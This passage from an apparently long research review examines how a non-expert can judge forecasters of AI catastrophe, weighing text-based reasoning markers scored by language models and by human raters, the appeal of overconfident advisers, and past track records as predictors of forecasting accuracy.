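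Carlsmith's own estimate is a real example. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by then at 65%. Becoming certain that it would be developed would, alone, have raised his risk estimate to 5/65, or about 8%. But he soon raised it to more than 10%. He isn't sure whether he had received enough new evidence to justify that or his first estimate was wrong, and he thinks it's better to say "oops" than to keep a bad number for the sake of consistency.

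### What an observer can infer

Carlsmith's change is a reason to distrust his earlier estimate, but not his new one. An observer might consider him inconsistent and prefer a colleague whose estimate never changed, but as with small updates in the tournament, that steadiness could come from a good first estimate or from ignoring evidence.

A record on other questions would help, but it would have to cover many of them. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement is at least 3. Someone who starts at 2% has an expected movement of about 0.02 per question, so reaching 3 would take around 150 resolved questions, compared with about 13 for someone who starts at 40%.

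The observer can learn more by asking a commentator beforehand what would change his mind, and by how much. If he says that a particular demonstration would raise his probability from 2% to 10%, and he is still at 2% after it happens, he owes her an explanation. She can notice this mismatch without understanding the demonstration.

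## Written reasoning: which features of a forecaster's text go with accuracy

A novice who can't ask experts what would change their minds can still read what they have written. Several research teams have tested how well text alone identifies good forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Four ways to score a text

The oldest method, which psychologists developed in the 1960s, is to score integrative complexity by hand. Integrative complexity is how far a writer recognises different perspectives on an issue and connects them. Trained coders score each passage from 1 to 7. A writer who sees only one right answer gets a 1, one who develops at least two perspectives gets a 3, and one who explicitly explains how they interact or trade off gets a 7. Coders ignore whether the claims are true, so a mistaken argument can score well.

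Hand-coding is slow, so later researchers wrote software to estimate the same score. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used it on tens of thousands of rationales. The manuscript version, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives an example in which forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote that the country had no fear of testing missiles and would probably do it again, if only to show its independence, and the software scored this rationale 1.5. Another rationale, which scored 4, was that North Korea might want attention and had got it with missile tests in 2017, but that too much attention could cause trouble with China.

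The software also separates two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing considerations that point in opposite directions, often with words like "however". Elaborative complexity means adding more reasons for the same conclusion, often with words like "moreover". The researchers expected dialectical complexity to predict accuracy better, because people who write that way tend to hold less extreme views, and forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident.

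Word-count dictionaries are simpler. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as tentativeness ("maybe", "perhaps"), the past ("ago", "did") or the future ("will", "soon"). It ignores context, so it counts "will" the same way in "he will resign" and "nobody knows whether he will resign".

Karvetski and his co-authors trained a classifier to detect comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases that a forecaster can use to estimate a base rate. They trained it on two rationales for each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without, so that it wouldn't mistake words about a question's topic for signs of a comparison class. It learned to look for words such as "average", "last" and "year". On more than 300 new rationales, its scores correlated at .52 with a researcher's ratings.

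The newest method is to define a feature in plain English and ask a large language model how well a text fits the definition. This needs no word list or labelled examples.

### What the earlier studies found

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The better forecasters wrote longer justifications, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47. They used more numbers and less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often, and expressed uncertainty in more of their sentences. They wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. They also used more first-person pronouns, but that difference could be due to chance, given how many features the researchers tested.

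A classifier trained on the text put forecasters in the correct group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two groups were expanded to 1,000 each, which included nearly everyone, it was correct about 65% of the time. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were signs of a good forecaster, while "will continue to" and "there will be" were signs of a bad one.

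The researchers also tried to identify good forecasters from only the first justification each person wrote. Of the 100 people their models ranked highest, 64 to 67 were in the more accurate half. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast did no better, with 62 of the top 100 in that half.

Zong and colleagues' results on uncertainty reversed when they compared forecasts by the same person. In company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, the analysts' more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements than their less accurate ones. Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters express more uncertainty in general, but that each person is more often right when she feels sure. The analysts who expressed more uncertainty did make slightly smaller errors on average, but 19 people are far too few to settle whether that holds generally. If this explanation is right,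 a novice should be cautious about an expert who always sounds certain, but take it seriously when a usually hesitant one sounds sure.

Karvetski and colleagues tested similar features on two other sets of data. One came from a 2019 tournament, where 485 people hired through Mechanical Turk wrote 27,507 rationales. The other was from the Good Judgment Project, with 69,263 rationales and 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters. The researchers averaged each person's text scores and correlated them with accuracy:

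| Feature of the text | Online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Integrative complexity overall | .17 | .28 |
| Tentative words | .17 | .03 |

References to comparison classes and reasoning that weighed both sides, marked by words like "however", predicted accuracy in both tournaments. Tentative words predicted accuracy only among the online workers, so a cautious tone is a less reliable sign than an argument that considers both sides.

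Length complicates these results because longer texts have more room for complexity of any kind. Among the online workers, word count correlated at .12 with accuracy and at more than .70 with each complexity score. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, for rationales of equal length, dialectical complexity would still correlate with accuracy at about .16, while the correlation for elaborative complexity would fall from .11 to about .04. Giving more reasons for the same conclusion therefore seems to add little to what length already predicts.

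The evidence on time and pronouns is weaker. Better forecasters wrote more about the past and less about the future in both tournaments, but the correlations among the online workers were only .13 and −.09. The manuscript's abstract listed past focus as a main finding, but the published abstract does not. More accurate forecasters used more first-person and fewer third-person pronouns in the Good Judgment Project, but first-person pronouns didn't predict accuracy among the online workers. Working in a team improved accuracy and went with more use of "I", so the link between "I" and accuracy may partly reflect conversation with teammates.

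The classifier's scores also predicted accuracy better than forecasters' descriptions of their own reasoning. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the classifier's scores. As with questionnaires about open-mindedness, self-reported good habits seem to be weaker evidence of accuracy than observed ones.

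### Scoring sixty patterns with a language model

Karvetski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to re-examine the Good Judgment Project's rationales. They defined 60 reasoning patterns in plain English and predicted in advance whether nearly all of these patterns would go with better or worse accuracy. "Inside View", for example, means analysing the current situation without considering precedents.

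The project had collected 424,764 rationales, but more than 37,000 of them consisted of the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers kept only the first rationale each person wrote on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463, with a median length of 35 words.

They gave each rationale to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with the question, the date and the forecaster's probability. For example, in late December 2013 one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January. He wrote that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un hadn't shown he was willing to discuss nuclear weapons. The model scored each rationale on all 60 patterns at once, giving 0 for no evidence of a pattern, 1 for some and 2 for clear evidence.

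Ten patterns were too rare to use. The researchers combined the other 50 into one score using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks predictors' weights and drops predictors that add too little. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they did the same with 122 features from older methods, including dictionaries, complexity software and the comparison-class classifier.

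They measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the question. For a forecaster's accuracy over a season, they used standardised scores averaged over at least ten questions. The percentages below are the rough chance of picking the more accurate of two forecasts or forecasters, using the formula given earlier:

| Method | Single forecast | Forecaster over a season |
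|---|---|---|
| Sixty patterns | .19 (56%) | .51 (67%) |
| Older methods | .06 (52%) | .39 (63%) |
| Sixty patterns, on questions resolved in 2025 | .16 (55%) | .46 (65%) |

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of questions from 2011 to 2015, and this could have lowered the model's ratings of rationales that led to wrong answers. To check for this, the researchers applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from a later experiment, whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025 (last row). Participants in that experiment estimated quantities instead of probabilities, but the correlations were almost as high.

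The design still favours the new method in that GPT-4o was given the forecaster's probability, while the older methods analysed only the text. This probably explains some of the gap between .19 and .06, because some of the most useful patterns depend on comparing the text with the probability.

The correlation is higher for forecasters than for single forecasts largely because averaging over many questions removes luck. But the season score also rewards later updates, and people who write good first rationales may be more engaged. Word count supports this possibility, since it had almost no correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts but correlated at .19 with accuracy over a season. A novice who reads several essays by one expert on AI catastrophe can't get the full benefit of averaging, because the essays all concern the same question.

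The choice of language model made little difference, as repeating the scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correlations of .15 and .54. Asking about each pattern separately mattered much more. When GPT-4o did this for a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of its scores matched the original scores. It scored 494 of the 500 as showing at least some "Simplification Bias" and 497 as having a clear mismatch between text and number. So if a novice asks a chatbot whether an expert's essay oversimplifies, a yes is weak evidence that it does.

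### Which patterns mattered

These are the weights for some of the patterns. A positive weight means the pattern went with better accuracy when the others were held constant, and a zero means LASSO dropped it. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so weights are comparable only within a column.

| Pattern | What the model looked for | Single forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Confidence | Says that something will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | −.019 | 0 |
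| Confirmation Bias | Gives evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence for others | −.010 | −.017 |
| Simplification Bias | Reduces a complex situation to a simplistic view | −.005 | −.036 |
| Inside View | Ignores past cases | 0 | −.027 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | The text and the probability don't match | −.005 | −.031 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The text and the probability match | +.023 | +.046 |
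| Timing | Takes account of the time left | +.001 | +.032 |
| Concrete Reasoning | Discusses how things would happen in the specific situation | +.003 | 0 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Calls an outcome inevitable or impossible | +.011 | +.014 |
| Actively Open Minded | Seeks contrary evidence and is open to changing views | 0 | +.003 |
| Updating | Revises or affirms an earlier forecast | −.001 | −.001 |

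Of the 36 patterns that individually correlated clearly with a forecaster's accuracy, 34 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted.

Agreement between a forecaster's text and the probability she gave had the largest positive weight in both columns. Someone who writes that a coup is very unlikely and then gives it 40% has either misjudged how to express her view as a probability or not thought it through. A novice can check for this kind of mismatch without technical knowledge if the expert gives a number.

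"Speculative Terms", a pattern for speculating about what "could" or "might" happen, was associated with lower accuracy. This is consistent with the earlier finding that good forecasters express more uncertainty, because "it seems unlikely" is a judgment about how probable something is, while "he could retaliate" only means that it is possible. A dictionary of tentative words can easily group the two together, which might help explain its inconsistent results.

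A single weight doesn't by itself show whether a habit helps or hurts accuracy. "Extreme Confidence" and "Inevitable or Impossible" describe similar language, yet their weights have opposite signs. The second may pick out cases where certainty was justified, such as a treaty that nobody could ratify in the two days left. But when two patterns overlap this much, the regression can give them opposite weights even if neither would look important alone.

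### "Actively Open Minded" and "Updating"

The pattern closest to actively open-minded thinking (AOT) had almost no weight. Its weight was +.003 for forecasters, about a fifteenth of the weight for matching text and number, and LASSO dropped it for single forecasts. "Updating" had a tiny negative weight in both cases. These results are weak evidence that open-mindedness and updating don't matter.

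LASSO tends to keep one of several overlapping predictors and drop or shrink the rest. "Confirmation Bias" is close to the opposite of "Actively Open Minded", because both concern whether someone looks for evidence against her favoured answer. "Confirmation Bias" had a substantial negative weight, so it may account for much of the predictive value that "Actively Open Minded" would otherwise have had.

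The same thing seems to have happened to other good habits. "Dialectical Reasoning", the pattern for "however"-type arguments, got no weight, and "Statistical Reasoning", which includes using comparison classes, got only +.001. Both had been among the best predictors in the 2022 study. In an ordinary regression, which doesn't shrink weights, "Actively Open Minded" had a weight of .019 for forecasters, about a third of the weight for matching text and number. The researchers give no margin of error.

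The "Updating" pattern provides almost no evidence about how a forecaster updates, because the researchers used only each person's first rationale on a question, which rarely discusses revising an earlier forecast. They excluded later rationales because those tended to be routine comments about the passage of time. Records of actual revisions are much better evidence.

Using only first rationales also makes open-mindedness harder to detect, because people show that they can change their minds mostly when new evidence comes in. A forecaster who spent an hour looking for counterarguments may mention only her conclusion in a 35-word rationale. We therefore can't learn much about AOT from this study, though these limitations aren't evidence in its favour.

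### A worked example

Suppose a question opens on 1 October and asks whether a country's finance minister will leave office by 31 December. Here are two invented rationales:

- Dora gives it 60%: "He's finished. Everyone is furious about the budget and the president never liked him. He will be gone within weeks."
- Emil gives it 12%: "Finance ministers here have left office in about one quarter in twelve. Two coalition parties want him out, which raises the odds. However, the president can't pass the budget without his faction, and only three months remain."

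Dora's text would probably score 2 for "Extreme Confidence", "Confirmation Bias", "Simplification Bias" and "Inside View". It also doesn't match her forecast of 60%, since someone who is sure that the minister will go should give a much higher number. Emil starts from a base rate of about 8%, adjusts it for a specific reason, gives a reason on the other side and considers the time left, and his number fits his text.

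A novice should prefer Emil's forecast, though he may still be wrong. Forecasts whose rationales scored in the lowest ninth of the study were 0.13 worse than the recent crowd on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. Those with rationales in the third-lowest ninth were only 0.04 worse, and those with higher-scoring rationales did slightly better. If Dora's rationale belongs in the lowest ninth and Emil's is well above it, his forecast should be about 0.1 better on average.

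Now Farid replaces Dora. He gives the same event 45% and writes, "Four of the last five ministers here who lost a budget vote left within three months. The vote is on 12 November, and two coalition parties say they will oppose it. However, their leaders have backed down before." Farid also uses past cases, considers both sides and gives a number that fits. He and Emil disagree mainly about which past cases are relevant, and scoring their texts can't settle that. The novice who has to choose between 2% and 40% for AI catastrophe may well be in the same position.

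### Text identifies poor forecasters better than good ones

The study's results show the same problem. The researchers sorted the combined text scores into nine equal groups and looked at how much accuracy improved within each third of the ranking, from its lowest group to its highest:

| | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (Brier points) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
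| Forecasters (standardised score) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Single forecasts, 2025 questions (rank from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forecasters, 2025 questions (rank from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For single forecasts, nearly all the useful information was in the bottom third. For forecasters in the original tournament, accuracy kept improving above that, but most of that advantage disappeared on the 2025 questions.

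The differences were much larger at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. A likely explanation is that we can tell from a text when its writer ignored base rates or counterevidence, but we can't tell from a competent text whether she chose the right base rate or weighed the evidence correctly. The shape of a bell curve can't explain the gap, because its extreme groups cover a wider range of scores at both ends, so we would expect somewhat larger differences at the top too.

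The correlation of .51 therefore overstates how much text scores would help someone choose between two good forecasters. The sample included many people who wrote careless rationales, and much of the correlation comes from distinguishing them from everyone else. Researchers who have thought about AI risk for years will mostly write texts that would pass a screen for carelessness, whether they put the risk at 2% or 40%.

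### Good reasoning on paper can be learned

All these correlations come from people who had little incentive to imitate good reasoning. In an experiment in its fourth year, the Good Judgment Project gave some forecasters that incentive by telling them it would judge them on how well their rationales followed its guidelines, which began with comparison classes. According to the 2022 study, this added about 21 words to their rationales and raised their comparison-class scores by about as much as training did. But it improved accuracy by only 0.04 on the standardised scale, compared with 0.09 for training.

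In the 2026 study, training changed how forecasters wrote but did not measurably improve their accuracy. The study compared 214 new forecasters whom the project had randomly assigned to training with 199 who had none. The trained group used more statistics, facts and news sources, and wrote 43 words on average instead of 29. Yet the two groups' accuracy over three seasons was practically the same (−0.12 and −0.13). The project's larger analyses did find that training helped, so the lack of a difference here may be due to the small sample. The result still doesn't support the idea that adopting these patterns makes someone more accurate.

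Language models make the patterns easier to produce. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared the explanations that human experts and language models gave for their risk estimates. A GPT model used each of 11 reasoning patterns more often than the humans did, by an average of 26 percentage points, partly because it wrote about three times as much. The patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates once the researchers accounted for the task and the panel. An essay that an expert drafts with a model's help may therefore contain many signs of careful reasoning that reveal little about how he reached his view.

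Even an honest forecaster may choose a number first and think of the reasons afterwards. This is a bigger worry with public experts, who usually write to persuade and have time to polish their arguments.

They also write at far greater length, and a scorer will find more patterns in a longer text. GPT-4o found 13.5 patterns per text in a subset of the project's rationales that averaged 133 words, compared with 10.7 in the main sample, which averaged 60 words. A book on AI risk would probably contain clear examples of most of the 60 patterns, good and bad, so checking which ones appear would hardly distinguish one book from another. Nobody has yet tested the scores on texts of that length, or on questions without a deadline, where a pattern like "Timing" would have little to measure.

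## Can readers recognise good judgment when they see it?

A language model produced the sixty-pattern scores, but a novice reading an essay about AI catastrophe normally relies on her own impression. It therefore matters whether people can tell good reasoning from bad. Researchers have asked forecasters to rate each other's rationales, and psychologists have studied which advisers people choose to follow.

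### Forecasters' ratings of each other

Karvetski and colleagues compared the language model's scores with two sets of human ratings. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a separate platform, who rated each one's usefulness from 1 to 5. The raters used a checklist from the project's training, which included finding comparison classes, adjusting forecasts as evidence changed and considering other perspectives. They saw the text but not the writer's probability. The analysis covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about 11 per rationale.

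The other ratings come from the later experiment on estimating quantities, whose questions resolved in 2025. Participants rated how helpful other people's rationales were for updating their own estimates, and each rationale in the analysis had at least three ratings.

The table gives correlations with accuracy, and the rough chance of picking the more accurate of two forecasts or forecasters:

| | Human ratings | Language model's pattern scores |
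|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecast | .07 (52%) | .23 (57%) |
| Tournament, forecaster over a season | .40 (63%) | .50 (67%) |
| 2025 questions, single forecast | .19 (56%) | .16 (55%) |
| 2025 questions, forecaster | .33 (61%) | .46 (65%) |

The tournament raters were hardly better than guessing at picking the better of two forecasts. They were much better at picking forecasters. The model did better still at this, but the difference could be due to chance, since only 141 forecasters had enough rated rationales.

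These raters had all made forecasts on the same questions, so they knew the background and had some idea of what a reasonable answer looked like. Someone who can't assess the technical arguments about AI would probably do worse.

She would also be judging alone, while these correlations use ratings averaged over several raters. Pairs of tournament raters who had scored at least 100 of the same rationales agreed only modestly, with an average correlation of .33 and an average kappa of .24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "above 3" or "3 and below", two raters agreed 69% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance.

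The raters' shared tastes had little to do with which single forecasts were accurate. Disagreement between raters doesn't explain this weak relationship, because averaging 11 raters' scores removes most of the noise. If two raters' scores correlate at .33, the average of 11 should have a reliability of about .85, and correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation with accuracy only from .07 to about .08. One rater's scores would have correlated with accuracy at about .04.

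### What the raters rewarded

Readers mostly rewarded facts and length. Average ratings correlated at .64 with the "Fact Based" pattern, meaning that most of a rationale consists of verifiable statements, and at .62 with length (the square root of the word count). With a correlation of .62, the longer of two rationales would get the higher rating about 71% of the time. But length had almost no correlation with forecasting accuracy in this sample (−.03).

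The raters recognised features of good reasoning but misjudged how much each one mattered. They tended to give higher marks to concrete reasoning and attention to timing, which were associated with accuracy, and lower marks to gut feeling, oversimplification and one-sided evidence, which were associated with error. But when Karvetski and colleagues put all the patterns and length into one regression predicting accuracy and another predicting ratings, the two sets of weights correlated at only .06.

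"Extreme Confidence" had the largest weight in the accuracy regression, a negative one, but almost no weight in the ratings. Dora, the invented forecaster who wrote that the finance minister was "finished", would probably have lost marks for offering so few facts but almost none for being so sure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters. The checklist didn't ask them to look for overconfidence. Because they couldn't see the probabilities, they also couldn't check whether a forecaster's number matched her text, and that match was the best sign of accuracy in the model's scores. A novice who reads an expert's essay and knows the expert's estimate can check this.

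### Why the 2025 ratings did better on single forecasts

The 2025 raters also tended to rate longer texts higher. Length correlated at .53 with their ratings, more than any of the sixty patterns did, so they didn't do better by ignoring it. Karvetski and colleagues don't test any explanation for the difference, but the most likely one is that the two groups judged different things. The tournament raters judged how well a text followed a checklist, and a long, well-researched rationale can follow a checklist well and still reach a poor conclusion. The 2025 raters judged whether a text gave them a reason to change their own estimates.

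People who explain an estimate of a quantity may also mention the number, which would let a rater dismiss an implausible one. Quantities also measure accuracy more finely than yes-or-no outcomes, which depend more on luck. But the finer measure can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have raised the correlation for the model's scores, which was lower on the 2025 questions than in the rated tournament sample.

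The model's pattern scores mostly separated careless rationales from the rest. The 2025 human ratings did that equally well and, unlike the model's scores, also distinguished among the better rationales. Accuracy rose by 0.03 within both the middle and top thirds of the human ranking, on a scale of ranks from 0 to 1. These gains are small, but a novice choosing between two competent experts needs this kind of information. In the tournament, differences between ratings above the bottom third didn't help predict the accuracy of single forecasts.

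For forecasters the pattern reverses, and the tournament ratings do better (.40 against .33). Length probably explains part of this, because people who wrote more did better on the tournament's season score, which counts later revisions. The 2025 measure used only people's initial estimates, so revising couldn't help them. Raters who favour long texts may therefore be identifying people who will keep working on a question. That is useful in a tournament but much less useful for judging an estimate that someone has already published.

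Human ratings and pattern scores overlapped only partly, so a reader might gain by using both. On the 2025 questions, the published correlations imply that the best combination of the two would correlate with accuracy at about .22 for single forecasts and .48 for forecasters, slightly more than either alone.

### The preference for confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students, without giving them a checklist, to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

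Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes research in which students assessed advisers who had judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, and most thought this adviser knew more. In one experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct judgments students believed the adviser had made.

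Most students would hire the adviser with the worse Brier score. If both advisers pick the right direction for 16 of the 24 stocks, but one is always 70% sure and the other always 95% sure, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.61 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing about the stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.50, which is better than the more confident adviser's score.

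People have some reason to prefer confident advisers. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports that confidence and accuracy often went together, though sometimes weakly, in earlier studies that let advisers express themselves naturally. But an adviser can easily exaggerate confidence, and may profit from it. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) found that advisers selling their advice in experiments were overconfident, which helped them sell, and became more overconfident when they had to compete.

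Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes such a market in work that Moore presented at a conference. Buyers had to guess people's weights and could see how confident each adviser was before paying for an estimate. In later rounds they tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but this tendency was weaker than their preference for confident advisers. AI experts who compete for readers and media attention may have a similar incentive to sound confident.

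### Does feedback correct it?

Evidence of mistakes can reverse the preference for confident people. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with fictional witnesses, in which an error did more damage to a witness's credibility if the witness had been confident about it. In one of them, according to the British Psychological Society, people first found the confident witness to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney interpret such results to mean that people sensibly assume confidence is justified until they see evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

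Sah and colleagues tested how much this depends on getting that evidence. Participants, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice from a fictional adviser and could then revise their estimates. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30%. Half the advisers of each kind were right about the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five.

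In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They rated advisers who had been confident and wrong least credible (2.23), below those who had been unconfident and wrong (2.84). Confidence raised credibility only for advisers who had been right (4.00, against 3.67 for unconfident advisers who had been right).

The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some people got it free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect estimate earned two. The table shows how far people moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 100% means adopting it completely:

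| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale, and the person bought some | 67% | 68% |
| For sale, and the person bought none | 83% | 42% |

When people got free feedback, they followed accurate advisers, and the effect of confidence could have been due to chance. Without feedback, they followed confident advisers whether or not the advice was right. The last two rows are harder to interpret because people chose whether to buy feedback.

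An adviser's confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. So people checked confident but wrong advisers, who most needed checking, less than they would have if those advisers had sounded unsure.

A novice assessing forecasts of AI catastrophe is in the same position as the people who got no feedback. She could check how an expert's other predictions turned out, but that takes work, and these results suggest she is less likely to do it if the expert sounds sure.

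Even free feedback may not correct people's impression of someone who conveys confidence nonverbally, for example through tone of voice or posture. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, ran five experiments in which people compared a confident person with a cautious one and then learned how each had performed. Both verbal and nonverbal confidence made a good first impression. After learning that the confident person had performed poorly, people preferred the cautious person to someone who had stated their confidence in words, but still preferred someone who had expressed it nonverbally to the cautious person.

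The researchers' explanation is that people who sound confident can later deny how sure they were, because nobody can say whether a loud voice meant 70% or 95%. The advantage of a confident manner disappeared when the researchers tied it clearly to a claim that could be proved false. An expert who publishes a probability is therefore easier to hold to account than one who sounds certain on a podcast, and a novice who goes by impressions will tend to wrongly penalise the expert who published.

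*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who did well on a test of overriding tempting wrong answers tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation justified certainty. Enjoying mental effort doesn't seem to make people similarly wary. In one of Price and Stone's experiments, people who enjoyed it more were, if anything, keener on the overconfident adviser.

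Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a reasonable cue, since a forecaster who is equally sure about everything can't be distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. But varied confidence helps only if it is higher on the predictions that come true, and readers can't check that until they know the outcomes.

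### Changes of mind and open-mindedness

The advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiments gave only one estimate per photograph, so the results don't directly show how people judge someone who changes her mind. They do suggest that her loss of credibility depends on how sure she was before. If readers treat a change of mind as an admission of error, an expert who drops from 95% to 40% should lose more credibility than one who drops from 60% to 40%.

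Readers would have some justification for this. A rational forecaster whose estimate is 95% should think it at most 8% likely that it will ever fall to 40%, while one whose estimate is 60% can think it up to 67% likely. But as with Carlsmith's revision, the larger fall is a reason to doubt only the old estimate, and a reader who also discounts the new one punishes the expert for correcting herself. Experts who expect that reaction have a reason to stick to their first number, which would make a record of small changes even less informative about them.

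The tournament ratings are indirect evidence of whether readers notice open-mindedness in a text. Karvetski and colleagues built a formula to predict the ratings from length and the sixty patterns, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at .74. "Actively Open Minded", "Updating" and "Dialectical Reasoning" all had zero weight, although the raters' checklist listed adjusting forecasts and considering other perspectives as things to value. "Elaborative Reasoning", giving several reasons for the same conclusion, had a small positive weight.

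As with the weights for accuracy, a weight of zero may only mean that a pattern overlaps with others. Texts that discuss objections, for example, tend to be longer. Still, a one-sided text with plenty of facts could apparently earn a high rating.

A reader may also mistake agreement for open-mindedness. The research on myside bias found that people tend to judge arguments for their own side as stronger. Someone who fears AI catastrophe may therefore think that a worried expert has answered the objections fairly and that a sceptic has brushed them aside, even if both gave them equal attention. The ratings can't rule this out, because every rater had her own forecast and may have found rationales more useful when they supported it. To separate agreement from open-mindedness, researchers would need to have readers with opposing views rate the same writers, and to test independently how those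 writers respond to evidence against their beliefs.

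## Track records compared with thinking-style markers

A record of scored forecasts is harder to misread in this way because outcomes don't depend on whether the reader agrees with the forecaster. Karvetski and colleagues compared such records with other markers of accuracy in 990 cases from the Good Judgment Project in which a forecaster took part in two consecutive seasons.

They correlated several indicators with people's accuracy over the later season and with the accuracy of single forecasts. The percentages are again the rough chance of picking the more accurate of two forecasters or forecasts:

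| Indicator | Forecaster over a season | Single forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .70 (75%) | .13 (54%) |
| Smaller updates | .57 (69%) | .13 (54%) |
| Sixty text patterns | .55 (69%) | .16 (55%) |
| More forecasts per question | .52 (67%) | .09 (53%) |
| Older text-analysis methods | .43 (64%) | .05 (52%) |
| Word count | .30 (60%) | .03 (51%) |

Past accuracy predicts forecasters' later accuracy better than thinking-style markers do, but the measure of accuracy also rewarded participation. The researchers multiplied each person's average standardised score by the share of the season's questions they had answered. Someone who answered 90% of the questions and beat the average by 0.3 got 0.27, while an equally good forecaster who answered 30% got 0.09. Past accuracy included the same adjustment, so part of the .70 reflects heavy participation in both years. The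 project's training and elite teams may also account for some of it.

Other data suggest that accuracy is less stable from year to year. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated at .37 between the project's second and third seasons and at .44 between the third and fourth.

The comparison was also unfair to past accuracy because that measure was a year old, while update size, forecast count and text came from the same season as the accuracy they predicted. People's effort and free time change over a year, and only the same-season indicators could reflect those changes.

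None of the correlations for single forecasts exceeded .16, because a single outcome depends so much on luck. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will look badly wrong one time in ten. Someone who relies on good records may therefore pick the better-founded of two probabilities more than 54% of the time, but a single outcome isn't enough to show this. A novice asking about AI catastrophe has only one question, so even a well-chosen expert could easily turn out to be wrong.

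Track records also help in choosing a group of forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the best ten or twenty according to one indicator, and combined them. The combined forecast improved most when they chose people by past accuracy or average text score, and improved little when they chose forecasts by the rationales written for them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) also found that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger, less selective ones.

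### Markers and records on equal terms

Atanasov and Himmelstein made a fairer comparison. Their review collected 89 published correlations between accuracy and its possible indicators. The median was .23, or .20 without the indicators based on accuracy itself. But the studies differed too much to compare directly, so they re-analysed the 515 forecasters from Atanasov and colleagues' study of updating, again using each person's traits and their forecasts on half of their questions to predict accuracy on the other half.

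| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | .74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | .60 |
| Smaller updates | .45 |
| More frequent updates | .32 |
| Intelligence | .27 |
| Bolder first forecasts | .15 |
| AOT | .10 |
| Political knowledge | .10 |
| Fox-like style | .08 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0 |

When both are measured over the same period, past accuracy predicts forecasting accuracy much better than update size does, and the questionnaires on thinking style are among the weakest predictors. People who rated themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate (.13). The fox-hedgehog questionnaire was very noisy, with a reliability of .31, so its low correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about whether foxes forecast better.

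### How soon a record overtakes traits

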